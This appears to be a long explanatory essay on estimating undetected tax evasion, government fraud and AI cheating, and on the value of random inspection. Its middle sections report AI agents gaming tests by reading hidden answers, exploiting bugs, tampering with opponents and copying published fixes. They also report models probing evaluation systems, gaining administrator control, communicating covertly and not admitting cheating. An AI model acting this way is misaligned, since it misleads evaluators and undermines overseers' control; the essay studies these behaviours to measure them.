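To estimate that part, IRS researchers start with the agency's random audits. Let dᵢ be the understated tax that an examiner finds on return i, negative if the taxpayer paid too much, and let wᵢ be the number of returns it stands for. The estimated total is Σ wᵢdᵢ. For 2014 to 2016, this total was $145 billion, according to GAO. A bigger sample would make it more precise, but it would still estimate only what these examiners would find if they audited everyone. The other $133 billion is an estimate of what they missed.

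### Comparing examiners

The extra $133 billion comes from a technique called detection-controlled estimation. IRS researchers compare the results of different examiners on the same type of income, allowing for other differences between the returns, and estimate what a hypothetical "best" examiner would have found. They then raise the other results to that level. The comparison generally requires each examiner to have audited at least 15 returns with that type of income.

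Suppose examiners A, B and C each audit 20 similar returns from plumbers. A finds an average of $4,000 in understated tax per return, B finds $2,000 and C finds $1,000, for a total of $140,000. If the returns are alike, B missed at least half of the understated tax and C at least three-quarters. If all three had found as much as A, the total would have been $240,000.

The correction can be wrong in either direction. If even A found only half of what the plumbers hid, the true total is $480,000. But if A disallowed legitimate expenses, the correction spreads that mistake across all 60 returns. IRS officials told GAO that they didn't know whether their correction was too high or too low.

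The correction also varies a lot by type of income. For people who run their own unincorporated businesses, it raised the estimate from $34 billion to $80 billion. Employers and banks report little of this income to the IRS, so the result probably depends more on what an examiner thinks to ask.

GAO found that the IRS had not examined why its examiners seemed to miss so much, or how much of the difference might come from flaws in the method. IRS researchers did not share their findings with the division that carries out the audits, and officials there were unfamiliar with the method. With only about 4,000 research audits a year, fewer examiners will have the 15 similar returns that the method needs. The IRS may have to supplement them with older data or ordinary audits, and ordinary audits would bring back the selective labels that random sampling avoids.

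The IRS agreed to look into the causes. In July 2025 it told GAO that it was developing a new method with an outside group and planned to use it in a tax gap publication in summer 2026. But the agency has fallen behind on these publications. In mid-November 2026 its 2022 estimate was still the latest, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026). That estimate put the gap at $696 billion, or $606 billion after late payments and enforcement.

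Johnson explains in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the IRS projected the 2022 figure from the 2014 to 2016 audits, adjusted for newer filing patterns. Such projections generally assume that taxpayers' behavior stays the same, so the estimate that they paid 85% of their tax voluntarily and on time in both periods is poor evidence that it did. Bell (2026) points out in *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount* that the overdue report covers 2023, so it won't show the effect of the staff cuts that began in 2025. It would at least give a baseline for measuring that effect.

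### Evasion at the top of the income scale

Comparing examiners won't reveal a type of evasion that none of them has the means to find. Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025) show in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* that this happened with the richest taxpayers. They used about 105,000 random audits from 2006 to 2013, including 12,003 of people in the top 1%. Examiners found that people in most of the income range had failed to report 4% to 5% of their true income, but they found only 0.6% unreported in the top 0.01%.

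The random audits must have missed a lot of the tax that the very richest Americans failed to pay. They implied that the top 0.01% had underpaid by less than 0.05% of the tax they owed, which suggested that the richest were also the most honest. The researchers checked this against ordinary audits. The IRS audited about 17% of the top 0.01% each year and recommended an average of $967 million in additional tax. That is at least 1.2% of the tax the whole group owed, even if everyone who wasn't audited had paid in full.

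IRS examiners often missed money in foreign accounts. A US crackdown that began in 2008 led thousands of people to report such accounts for the first time. The IRS had already audited 187 of these people at random, and its examiners had noticed the unreported accounts in fewer than five cases. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the examiners, because anyone they had caught earlier would probably not have been in this group. But examiners rarely found hidden accounts in the full set of random audits either, whereas almost 7% of the top 0.01% were later on the researchers' lists of likely offshore evaders.

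The random audits also missed income hidden inside private companies whose profits count as their owners' personal income. An examiner who audited an owner usually didn't check whether the company had reported its profits correctly. As a result, up to half of the highest earners' taxable income was not fully examined.

A separate program of random audits found that S corporations, one type of these companies, had left out about 20% of their net income. Even these audits found only about 5% missing at large companies with owners in the top 0.1%. That figure may also be too low, because high-income owners of large companies were especially likely to use an insurance arrangement that the IRS considers abusive.

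The total size of these gaps is much less certain. For foreign accounts, Guyton and colleagues multiply an estimated $1,058 billion of American wealth in tax havens by the 95% share hidden from the IRS and by a 6% return, which gives about $60 billion of hidden income a year. With more cautious or bolder assumptions, the estimate ranges from $29 billion to $165 billion. Based on the random audits alone, the top 1% account for 11.4% of all unreported income. Adding hidden offshore and company income raises their share to between 20% and 44%.

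The researchers stress that their findings apply to the audit methods of 2006 to 2013. Foreign banks began reporting Americans' accounts to the IRS in 2014, so offshore evasion has probably become easier to detect.

These blind spots also affect the earlier simulations of audit selection, which used random audits from 2010 to 2014. Even the oracle in those simulations was limited to what research examiners had found. A model trained on these audits to find unpaid tax would learn to treat a rich person with a hidden Swiss account as honest.

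### Simulating the cost of fraud

Nobody runs random audits of all federal spending, so GAO's *Fraud Risk Management* (2024) used a simulation, based on data from fiscal years 2018 to 2022, to estimate how much the government loses to fraud. It estimated losses of $233 billion to $521 billion a year, or about 3% to 7% of federal spending commitments. Over the same period, agencies reported $4.4 billion to $7.3 billion a year in fraud that a court or similar body had confirmed, which is less than a thirtieth of even the low estimate.

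The confirmed figures are certainly too low, because they leave out settlements and depend on agencies to report properly. The Defense Department reported no confirmed fraud for 2021, although its own inspector general had counted at least $1.1 billion.

GAO sorted fraud into three categories: proven, detected but not proven, and undetected. It collected data on the first two from 12 agencies that account for about 90% of spending. Data on undetected fraud don't exist, so the analysts tried several possible relationships between detected and undetected fraud. They simulated total losses many times, each time drawing a random value for each uncertain quantity. The published range covers the middle 90% of the results.

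A simpler version shows how much the answer depends on what analysts assume about undetected fraud. Suppose investigators have detected $10 billion of fraud, and analysts think that undetected fraud is between one and nine times as large. If every value in that range is equally likely, the middle 90% of the simulated totals runs from $24 billion to $96 billion. If the analysts raise the upper limit to 19 times, the middle 90% runs from $29 billion to $191 billion. The data are the same in both cases, and running the simulation more times wouldn't show which assumption is better.

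GAO's published range for government-wide fraud depends heavily on assumptions, and GAO acknowledges that the true figure could lie outside it. The Concord Coalition's *New GAO Report Provides First-Ever Estimate of Government-Wide Fraud* calls the range a confidence interval, which makes it sound as if it came from a random sample, like a pollster's margin of error.

The White House budget office rejected the estimate, objecting that it came from a simulation model and not from losses estimated by individual programs, according to FedManager's *Federal Government Loses Up to $521 Billion a Year Due to Fraud*. That description is fair, but it doesn't show that the estimate is too high. GAO replied that its estimate was in line with several others, including a British government body's estimate of 0.5% to 5%. Most of those studies also had to guess at undetected fraud, so their agreement with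 GAO's estimate is only weak evidence that it is right.

Estimates for a single program can differ just as much. The Small Business Administration's inspector general identified $200 billion of potentially fraudulent pandemic loans, while the agency itself estimated probable fraud at $36 billion. Part of the gap may exist because the inspector general included loans that were only potentially fraudulent.

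Some programs use random samples to estimate improper payments. Reviewers check whether each sampled payment has the right documents, and in 2022 the estimates totaled $247 billion across 82 programs. Every fraudulent payment is also improper, yet the top of the fraud range is more than twice that total. One reason is that the samples cover only some programs. Another is that reviewers don't check whether the documents are forged, a weakness much like that of the random tax audits.

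The fraud estimate leaves out tax fraud, which GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) separately estimates at $116 billion to $304 billion a year. That range is based on IRS fraud cases, the hidden economy and the part of the tax gap that may be fraud. The last of these is hard to estimate because the IRS can't reliably separate deliberate evasion from honest mistakes.

### Tests that make cheating countable

Researchers who study AI agents can record everything an agent does, so they don't have to choose which cases to inspect. But they have difficulty recognizing a cheat among thousands of recorded actions.

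One way to measure cheating is to set tasks that nobody can complete honestly. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) describes one such benchmark, ImpossibleBench (Zhong and colleagues, 2025), which changes the tests of ordinary programming problems so that no correct solution can pass. For example, the instructions might ask for a program that adds two numbers, while the test requires 2 + 2 to equal 5. If 20 out of 100 attempts pass, all 20 must have exploited or edited the tests, whereas 20 passes on a normal task could be any mixture of honest work and cheating. The pass rate still leaves out agents that tried to cheat and failed.

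Roth and colleagues kept the tasks solvable and planted ways to cheat. They gave agents text-based games and a set of computer files. In some games, a hidden file held the answer, or the game's code contained a bug that let a player break the rules. In two-player games, the agent could find and read its opponent's private instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw. The program running the game recorded whenever an agent cheated in one of these ways.

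The researchers tested 12 models on 21 games. The table shows how often five of the models used each opening in a series of three games.

| Model | Read the hidden answer | Exploited the bug | Read the opponent's instructions | Inserted text for the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |
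| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% |
| Average of all 12 | 12.7% | 34.8% | 17.5% | 3.8% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was by far the most likely of the 12 models to tamper with its opponent, but it would look like the most honest in a test that covered only bug exploitation. A developer can therefore learn little about other types of cheating from an estimate based on one type.

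The researchers also gave five models harder versions of the games, such as the word game Wordle with fewer guesses and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with more disks. For most models and games, the rate of cheating rose steadily with difficulty. This fits the view that optimizers look for the easiest route, since using the hidden answer saves more effort when the puzzle is hard. A developer who tests an agent only on easy tasks will therefore probably underestimate how much it cheats.

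Some of these hacks may be innocent, since the standard instructions didn't forbid agents to open other files, and a weak model might trigger a bug by accident. But accidents don't explain all of them. Agents still hacked, though less often, when the researchers explicitly prohibited it. In a run of ten Wordle games, a model that had read the answer once almost always did so again.

### Cheating that nobody planted

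Planted bugs can't show how often agents find openings the designers overlooked. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, looked for these in its own cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters. Some actions are forbidden, such as attacking the computer that runs the test or searching the internet for the solution. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model AISI checked tried to cheat at least some of the time, with no clear trend by capability.

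In one case, staff set up a task incorrectly and made it impossible to solve, as ImpossibleBench tasks are by design. The model tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems by running code on an outside internet service, and set off a security alert.

AISI used another language model as a monitor to read the records and flag cheating. To estimate how much the monitor missed, the staff tested it on cases that people had already identified. If a monitor catches 80 of 100 known cases and flags 40 new ones, the true number of new cases might be about 50. But this assumes that new cases are no harder to spot than known ones. If agents cheat in ways that people haven't noticed either, 50 is too low, just as the tax correction is too low when even the best examiner misses something. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds.

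Asking the models whether they cheated is not a good alternative, because they didn't consistently admit it when AISI asked. They described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

AISI staff also manually reviewed the records behind their published capability results. They know of no successful cheating in those records, but they could have missed some.

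### Evidence that could settle a dispute

The best way to find out what an inspector misses is to test them on cases whose answer is known. AI researchers can make such cases easily and in large numbers. Tax researchers got a few by luck when people with foreign accounts came forward after a random audit had cleared them. A benefits department could submit invented claims, some honest and some fraudulent, and count how many frauds its staff missed and how many honest claims they rejected. But the test would cover only the types of fraud that its designers thought of.

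Another way is to have two teams inspect the same cases without seeing each other's results. Suppose one team finds 30 problems, the other finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the problems, there are 20/0.4 = 50 in total. The teams found 38 different problems between them, so they missed 12. In general, the estimated total is

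n₁n₂ / m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each team found and m is the number they both found.

The IRS told GAO that it can't audit the same taxpayer twice, but two teams can still read the same return. In a pilot on returns with incomes above $30 million, the agency's specialists in wealthy taxpayers generally identified different potential problems than the regular research examiners did. If only 3 problems had been on both lists in the example, the estimated total would have been 200. The pilot suggests that regular examiners miss many problems on the highest-income returns. However, the formula would overestimate the total if the two teams were looking for different things, and underestimate it if there were some problems neither team could detect.

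Disputes about common tax errors are fairly easy to settle, as long as the IRS keeps auditing returns at random. The evidence shows that random audits missed a lot among the highest earners, but not exactly how much. Card companies learn about most missed fraud from their customers. AI developers can measure how often a model exploits loopholes they planted, but for other loopholes they know only a minimum.

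The amount of federal fraud is the hardest to estimate, because nobody has investigated a random sample of payments across the government thoroughly enough to detect forged documents. A single program could investigate a random sample of its own payments. In a sample of 1,000, investigators would expect to find about 30 frauds if the rate were 3% and about 70 if it were 7%, a difference too large to be due to chance. They would have to contact the person or company behind each payment, and even then they would miss some frauds.

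## Whether more capable models make the problem worse

Researchers can use planted loopholes and hidden tests to compare how often different models cheat, but they disagree about whether more capable models will cheat more. Some expect them to, because a stronger optimizer tries a wider range of behavior, so it is more likely to find something that a flawed reward scores too highly. The flexible tax classifiers that found less revenue than a simple one are a small example. Others expect less cheating, because a more capable model can better work out what the user wanted and can more often do the task honestly, so it has less need for shortcuts.

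This question is hard to answer partly because "more capable" can mean larger, trained for longer, allowed to reason for longer, or newer and better at tests.

### Two early experiments

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for agents in four simulations: highway traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing and a video game. They trained networks of very different sizes on these rewards. With five of the nine, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those five it fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size.

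In one traffic simulation, a car had to merge onto a busy highway. The goal was a short average commute, but the reward was average speed. Smaller networks let the car merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped it on the ramp. Suppose 19 cars are traveling at 60 miles an hour and would all slow to 55 to let in a twentieth. The average speed is 55 if the twentieth car merges and 57 if it never moves, so the reward is higher when it is left stranded.

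A sudden drop is a problem for developers because tests on smaller models don't predict it. The other four rewards did not cause this harm. One gave the pilot of a video-game plane points for surviving without shooting. Larger networks flew better, and the true score also rose.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described a more gradual decline. The three researchers used a large reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then trained language models against the imitations. With reinforcement learning, the true reward followed the curve

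R(d) = d(α − β log d).

R is the change in true reward since training began, and log is the natural logarithm. The distance d measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(p/p₀) over the trained model's answers, where p and p₀ are the probabilities of an answer under the trained and starting models. The constant α reflects how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β how strongly further training erodes the gain.

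The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d ≈ 4.5, where R ≈ 1.79. If training continues to d = 8, then

R(8) = 8(1 − 0.4 × 2.08) ≈ 1.35,

so the model has lost a quarter of its gain. At d ≈ 12.2 it has lost all of it.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so using a more capable one slowed the decline in true reward. The size of the model being trained mattered much less. The 6-billion-parameter model started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between the reward model's score and the true reward was nearly the same for both. The researchers had expected the larger model to start declining sooner. They tested only these two sizes. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the same rise and fall has since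 appeared with other training methods and model sizes.

### The same flawed reward at different sizes

Several experiments from 2026 kept the reward and the training method fixed and changed only the size of the model. Two of them produced opposite results.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models to solve programming problems and rewarded them for passing an incomplete set of tests with three loopholes. One loophole let a program pass by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. They counted a program as a hack when it passed at least 80% of the flawed tests but less than 10% of the complete set.

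In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about pictures and refuse dangerous ones. Their flawed reward strongly favored refusing. A much larger model then judged which responses were hacks.

| Model size (parameters) | Hack rate, programming | Hack rate, pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2 billion | 8% | 42.6% |
| 4 billion | n/a | 33.2% |
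| 7 to 8 billion | 48% | 19.1% |
| 14 billion | 65% | n/a |
| 32 billion | n/a | 18.3% |

A likely explanation is that the two exploits differ in difficulty. A small model may never discover how to fool a set of software tests, but any model can learn to refuse. If so, greater capability increases hacking when the exploit is harder than the honest task, and reduces it when the honest task is harder. Neither team tested this. The programming figures may also be flawed, because the 14-billion-parameter model seems to have had extra instruction-following training that the 7-billion-parameter model lacked.

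In Beigi's experiment, the 14-billion-parameter model hacked more as it got much better at telling hacks from solutions. The researchers showed it the same set of hacked programs at different stages of its training. At step 40, its reasoning treated 82% of them as correct solutions. By step 200, that had fallen to 14%, and it recognized 74% as failing the task. Meanwhile, its own hack rate was climbing toward 65%.

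Mahmoud and colleagues got mixed results when they repeated their medical training with the weak verifier on models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The outside panel gave the larger models higher scores, but the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected grew at a similar rate at every size.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), Raychev, Lile and Rafailov trained models to write stories, with an AI judge choosing the better of two attempts. When the judge gave only a verdict, larger writers earned higher ratings. When the judge reasoned before its verdict, the largest writer reached the highest peak rating, but its ratings began to fall after about 130 training steps, compared with 320 for a writer half its size. A reference model from the same family as the judges gave these ratings, so they may reflect preferences the models share more than the quality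 of the writing.

### Comparing released models

Comparisons of commercial models are less controlled, because the models differ in size, data and training all at once. But these comparisons cover much stronger systems.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek long tasks such as searching computer logs or speeding up a program. One log search takes about eight commands to do honestly. OpenAI's o3 did it in two commands by finding the grader's answer file and copying the answers. Thaman also wrote harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits but the same shortcuts. The table shows seven of the models.

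| Model | Tasks completed | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of tasks, but on the standard versions Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated, while o3 cheated in almost one run out of eight. Capability can't explain that difference, but training might. DeepSeek's V3 and R1-Zero share a design and their initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, and R1-Zero exploited its tasks 23 times as often. Thaman warns that the rest of their later training also differed, so reinforcement learning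 may not explain the whole gap.

All 13 models cheated more on the harder tasks, though the increases for the two Claude models are too small to mean much individually. A typical honest solution took 12 commands on the standard tasks and 23 on the harder ones. These results support the argument that a better model needs fewer shortcuts on a given task. But people give better models harder work, so the need for shortcuts may not shrink in practice.

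*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) presents eight test environments, five of which involve no programming. In one, a customer service agent is told to send every customer a link for rating the conversation, but it can improve its ratings by not sending the link to angry customers. Grok 4 exploited the environments most often, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often.

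The researchers also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Exploit rates rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170%, so a rate of 10% would become 13% to 27%. The average increase was 43% in environments without programming and 301% in environments with programming. Some of the increase is due to capability, because a few of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the complicated tasks to cheat.

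A test that let the same model reason for longer separated the effects of capability and training better, because longer reasoning makes a model more capable without any new training. All six models cheated more at the high reasoning setting than at the low one, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error.

### SpecBench and the Cursor audit

Two programming studies from mid-2026 seem to contradict each other. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, set 30 projects, from a small file reader to an entire operating system. The agents could see tests that checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests checked whether the same features worked together. The researchers measured hacking as

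gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests.

Nearly all the models scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but those with higher scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, had smaller gaps. Gaps were also larger in longer projects. The 90th-percentile gap across runs grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code.

Cheating and unfinished work can both produce this gap, though. One agent's database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the agent had written each feature separately and never made them share information. Zhao and colleagues don't consider this deliberate, and they found such failures far more often than deliberate exploits. The trend with capability may therefore be mainly due to better models writing better software.

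SpecBench also reports a blatant exploit. A search program chose among several attempts by OpenAI's Codex agent to write a compiler, which translates code into instructions a computer can run. One attempt was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The program instead kept an attempt that looked up stored answers to the visible tests and passed 97% of them but none of the hidden ones. On this benchmark, better models reduced the gap between visible and hidden pass rates, but giving the search more steps didn't reliably close it, and the worst cases often got worse.

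Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a June 2026 audit by the coding-tool company Cursor, found a different trend. It used SWE-bench, a set of tests based on real bugs that programmers have already fixed in public projects. An agent with internet access can simply find the published fix. When an AI auditor reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on a version called SWE-bench Pro, it judged that 63% of the successful ones had done so. Jain then blocked the project history and most internet access and ran the tests again. These are the results on another version, SWE-bench Multilingual, with each GPT and Claude model at its highest listed setting:

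| Model | Score with access blocked | Points lost by blocking access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Composer 2.5 | 71.6% | 7.5 |

The loss grew with each new Claude model but not with the newer GPT model, so the evidence that newer models cheat more comes mainly from one company's models. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, had the lowest score of the six with access blocked and the second-largest loss. On SWE-bench Pro, it lost 20.7 points, the most in the study.

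On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% with access and 73.0% without. If it looked up the fix for 63% of the problems it solved, those problems account for about 55 points of its score, but blocking access lowered the score by only 14 points. This suggests it could have solved about three-quarters of them by itself. The estimate is rough, because the auditor may have made mistakes, but it counts against the idea that capable models take shortcuts only when they need them. Using a published fix is sensible for a programmer at work, but it is a problem here because the score is supposed to measure the ability to work one out.

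### How often, how elaborate and how harmful

The dispute is partly about three different quantities: how often models exploit a flaw, how elaborate their exploits are, and how much harm each exploit does.

The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often is mixed. The UK AI Security Institute found no clear trend with capability in its cybersecurity tests. According to Rogero, ImpossibleBench found that more capable models cheated more, except among Claude models. A model's rate of cheating also depends heavily on the test. Claude Opus 4.6's score barely fell when Cursor blocked its access, but Rogero cites a finding by METR, an independent evaluator, that the model tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of another set of programming tasks.

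Exploits have become more elaborate. The boat in the racing game only had to drive in circles. In 2026, Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which public test it was taking and looked for the encoded answers online. It succeeded in two documented runs and failed in 16. That July, OpenAI models attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on an assignment. Rogero reports that the models had already spent more than two months exploiting one of OpenAI's internal systems, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI fixed the flaws and continued training, and within days the models found another way to communicate. A weak model couldn't have carried out these later exploits. But they are individual incidents, so they don't show how often capable models behave this way.

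Harm doesn't necessarily fall in proportion to the hack rate. In the experiment with pictures, the hack rate fell by more than half from the smallest model to the largest, but the average loss of quality from training fell by only about a third, from 0.98 to 0.64 on a ten-point scale. Even at 32 billion parameters, 54.9% of responses were worse than those the model gave before reinforcement learning.

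Suppose an older model hacks 10 tasks in every 100, and each hack takes an hour to find and repair. A newer model hacks only 2, but each takes 20 hours because the faulty work looks so convincing. The hack rate falls by 80%, while the total time spent finding and repairing hacks rises from 10 hours to 40. Most of these studies count exploits without measuring how much work each would cause outside a test, so their results can't rule out this outcome.

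### Separating capability from training

A better study would vary size and training method independently to separate their effects. Researchers could take three sizes of one model family and train copies of each in three ways: on examples alone, by reinforcement learning with a sound reward, and by reinforcement learning with a flawed one. Each combination of size and method would need several runs, because a model might find an exploit by chance in any one run. Five runs each would make 45, which is feasible for small models but very expensive for the largest.

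The researchers should test every model on the same tasks, and then on tasks chosen for each model so that it can solve about half of them honestly. If larger models cheat less on the first set but not on the second, they are probably cheating less because the work is easier for them. Recording the damage and the number of steps in each exploit, as well as how often models cheat, would let the researchers compare the three separately.

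Yao and colleagues came closest to this design. In a separate test, they rewarded models for giving one exact refusal phrase and penalized every other response. They trained models of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters with each of three reinforcement learning algorithms. With DAPO, the hack rate fell from 67.2% in the smallest model to 45.5% in the largest. Size made little difference with the other two algorithms, as the rate stayed at 67% to 68% with RLOO and between 48% and 53% with GRPO.

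## Whether random inspection is worth its cost

An AI developer can rerun a test for little more than the price of the computing time, but an inspection office that wants to learn about neglected cases has to spend staff hours on them and trouble people who have often done nothing wrong. Even so, critics who blame the data recommend random inspection as the main remedy.

Statisticians call this a trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Exploitation means inspecting the cases that look most promising given current knowledge, and exploration means inspecting cases to learn from their results. An exploratory inspection can displace a more promising one, so what it teaches has to improve later inspections enough to make up for the loss.

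### Weighting each result by its chance of inspection

An office doesn't have to choose all its cases by lottery. It only has to give every case some known chance of inspection, p, and divide each result by p. If yᵢ is what the inspection of case i finds, the estimated total for the whole population is

Σ yᵢ / pᵢ, summed over the inspected cases.

This method is called inverse-probability weighting. A case with a 1% chance of inspection counts as 100 cases if it is inspected and zero if it is not, so on average it counts once. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many random draws, as long as every case has some chance of inspection.

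Suppose an office has 100,000 cases and can make 1,000 inspections. It inspects the 950 cases with the highest scores, so each of those has an inspection probability of p = 1, and draws the other 50 at random from the remaining 99,050. Each random inspection represents 1,981 cases.

| | Inspections | Violations found | Weight | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 950 | 570 | 1 | 570 |
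| Random draw | 50 | 5 | 1,981 | 9,905 |
| Total | 1,000 | 575 | | 10,475 |

Without weights, the office would put the violation rate at 57.5%. With them, the estimate is about 10.5%.

The estimate is very uncertain. With 5 violations in 50 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 3.3% to 21.8%, which puts the total between about 3,900 and 22,200 violations. That range is too wide for a budget forecast. But even at the low end, the 950 targeted inspections caught less than 15% of the violations, so 50 random inspections are enough to show that the office is missing most of them.

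Random inspection loses few violations in this example. If 40% of the 50 next-highest cases had violations, the office gave up 20 violations to find 5, a loss of about 2.5% of its total.

Estimates of money are harder. If the office decides on each case independently, the variance of the estimate is

Σ yᵢ²(1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ, summed over all cases,

so a large error with a small chance of inspection contributes an enormous amount. If one of the 50 random cases contains a $100,000 error, that case alone adds $198 million to the estimate, and a different draw would probably have missed it. Pooling several years helps. With 25 violations in 250 random inspections, the range for the violation rate narrows to about 6% to 14%, provided the rate hasn't changed in the meantime.

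The formula also suggests inspecting cases at a higher rate when large errors are likely. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) proposes a version of this for insurance claims, in which a claim's chance of investigation is proportional to its predicted likelihood of fraud. A claim scored at 30% would be 30 times as likely to be chosen as one scored at 1%, but the second could still be chosen. Always investigating the claims most likely to be fraudulent can leave a model with inaccurate estimates no matter how many claims it processes, while choosing purely at random catches little when fraud is rare.

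### Revenue and an estimate from the same audits

The IRS has traditionally used random audits to measure unpaid tax and targeted audits to collect it. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) asked whether one set of audits could do both. They simulated audit selection using the agency's research audits from 2006 to 2014. Each year, a selection rule could pick 600 returns from more than 10,000, and the results became available only after a delay. The picks in the first two years were entirely random, to give the models initial training data.

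One rule always selected the returns with the highest predicted adjustment. Another did the same with 90% of its budget and spent the rest on returns chosen at random. A third, which the researchers designed, grouped returns by predicted adjustment, drew groups with odds that rose with the prediction, and then picked returns at random within the groups drawn. In the table, bias is the average error in the estimate of mean unpaid tax, and scatter is how much that estimate varied between simulations.

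| Selection rule | Tax found | Bias | Scatter | No-change rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| 10% random, estimate from the model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| 10% random, estimate from the random part only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Odds that rise with the prediction | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
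| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Random exploration did not increase revenue here. Always following the predictions found the most tax, although its lead over the two mixed rules was small enough to be chance. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the predictions were so noisy, and the returns changed so much from year to year, that even this rule examined a wide variety of cases by accident. They warn that this may not hold in a larger population. The rule also had more resources than most offices could provide, with two years of random data to start from and a budget that covered about 6% of the available returns, about ten times the IRS's actual audit rate.

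Exploring with a 10% random share improved the estimate, cutting its bias by more than half. The researchers prefer their own rule because it is unbiased by design, but its scatter is large. Combining bias and scatter into a single typical error gives about 24% for their rule, 19% for the rule that only followed predictions, and 10% for the 10% random share with a model-based estimate. An agency that wanted the most accurate figure for one year might well choose the last of these.

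The argument for an unbiased method is that an agency can calculate the method's chance error from its own data and reduce that error by averaging over several years, but can't do either with a bias of unknown size. Federal rules have also pushed agencies toward unbiased methods. Guidance from 2018 called for statistically valid estimates of improper payments, with a margin of error within 3 percentage points at 95% confidence, though later guidance gave agencies more discretion. In the earlier example, where about 10% of cases had violations, achieving that margin would take roughly 380 random inspections instead of 50.

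### Customs inspections in four countries

Exploration had a much larger effect on revenue in a study of customs fraud. *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) used several years of import records from three African countries whose officers had inspected nearly everything, so the records included the true result even for items a selection rule would have skipped. Each simulation started with a month of data, lowered the inspection rate to 10%, and retrained the model every week on the items it had selected.

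They compared a rule that inspected only the model's top suspects with one that chose a tenth of its inspections at random. *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Mai, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) later added a fourth country, used a different model and varied the random share from 0 to 100%. The revenue figures below are shares of the most that the same number of inspections could have collected.

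| Country | Revenue with no random inspections (Kim) | Revenue with 10% random (Kim) | Best random share (Mai) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 59.6% | 61.5% | 0% |
| N | 83.2% | 84.0% | 0% |
| T | 15.6% | 56.7% | 10% |
| C | n/a | n/a | 20% |

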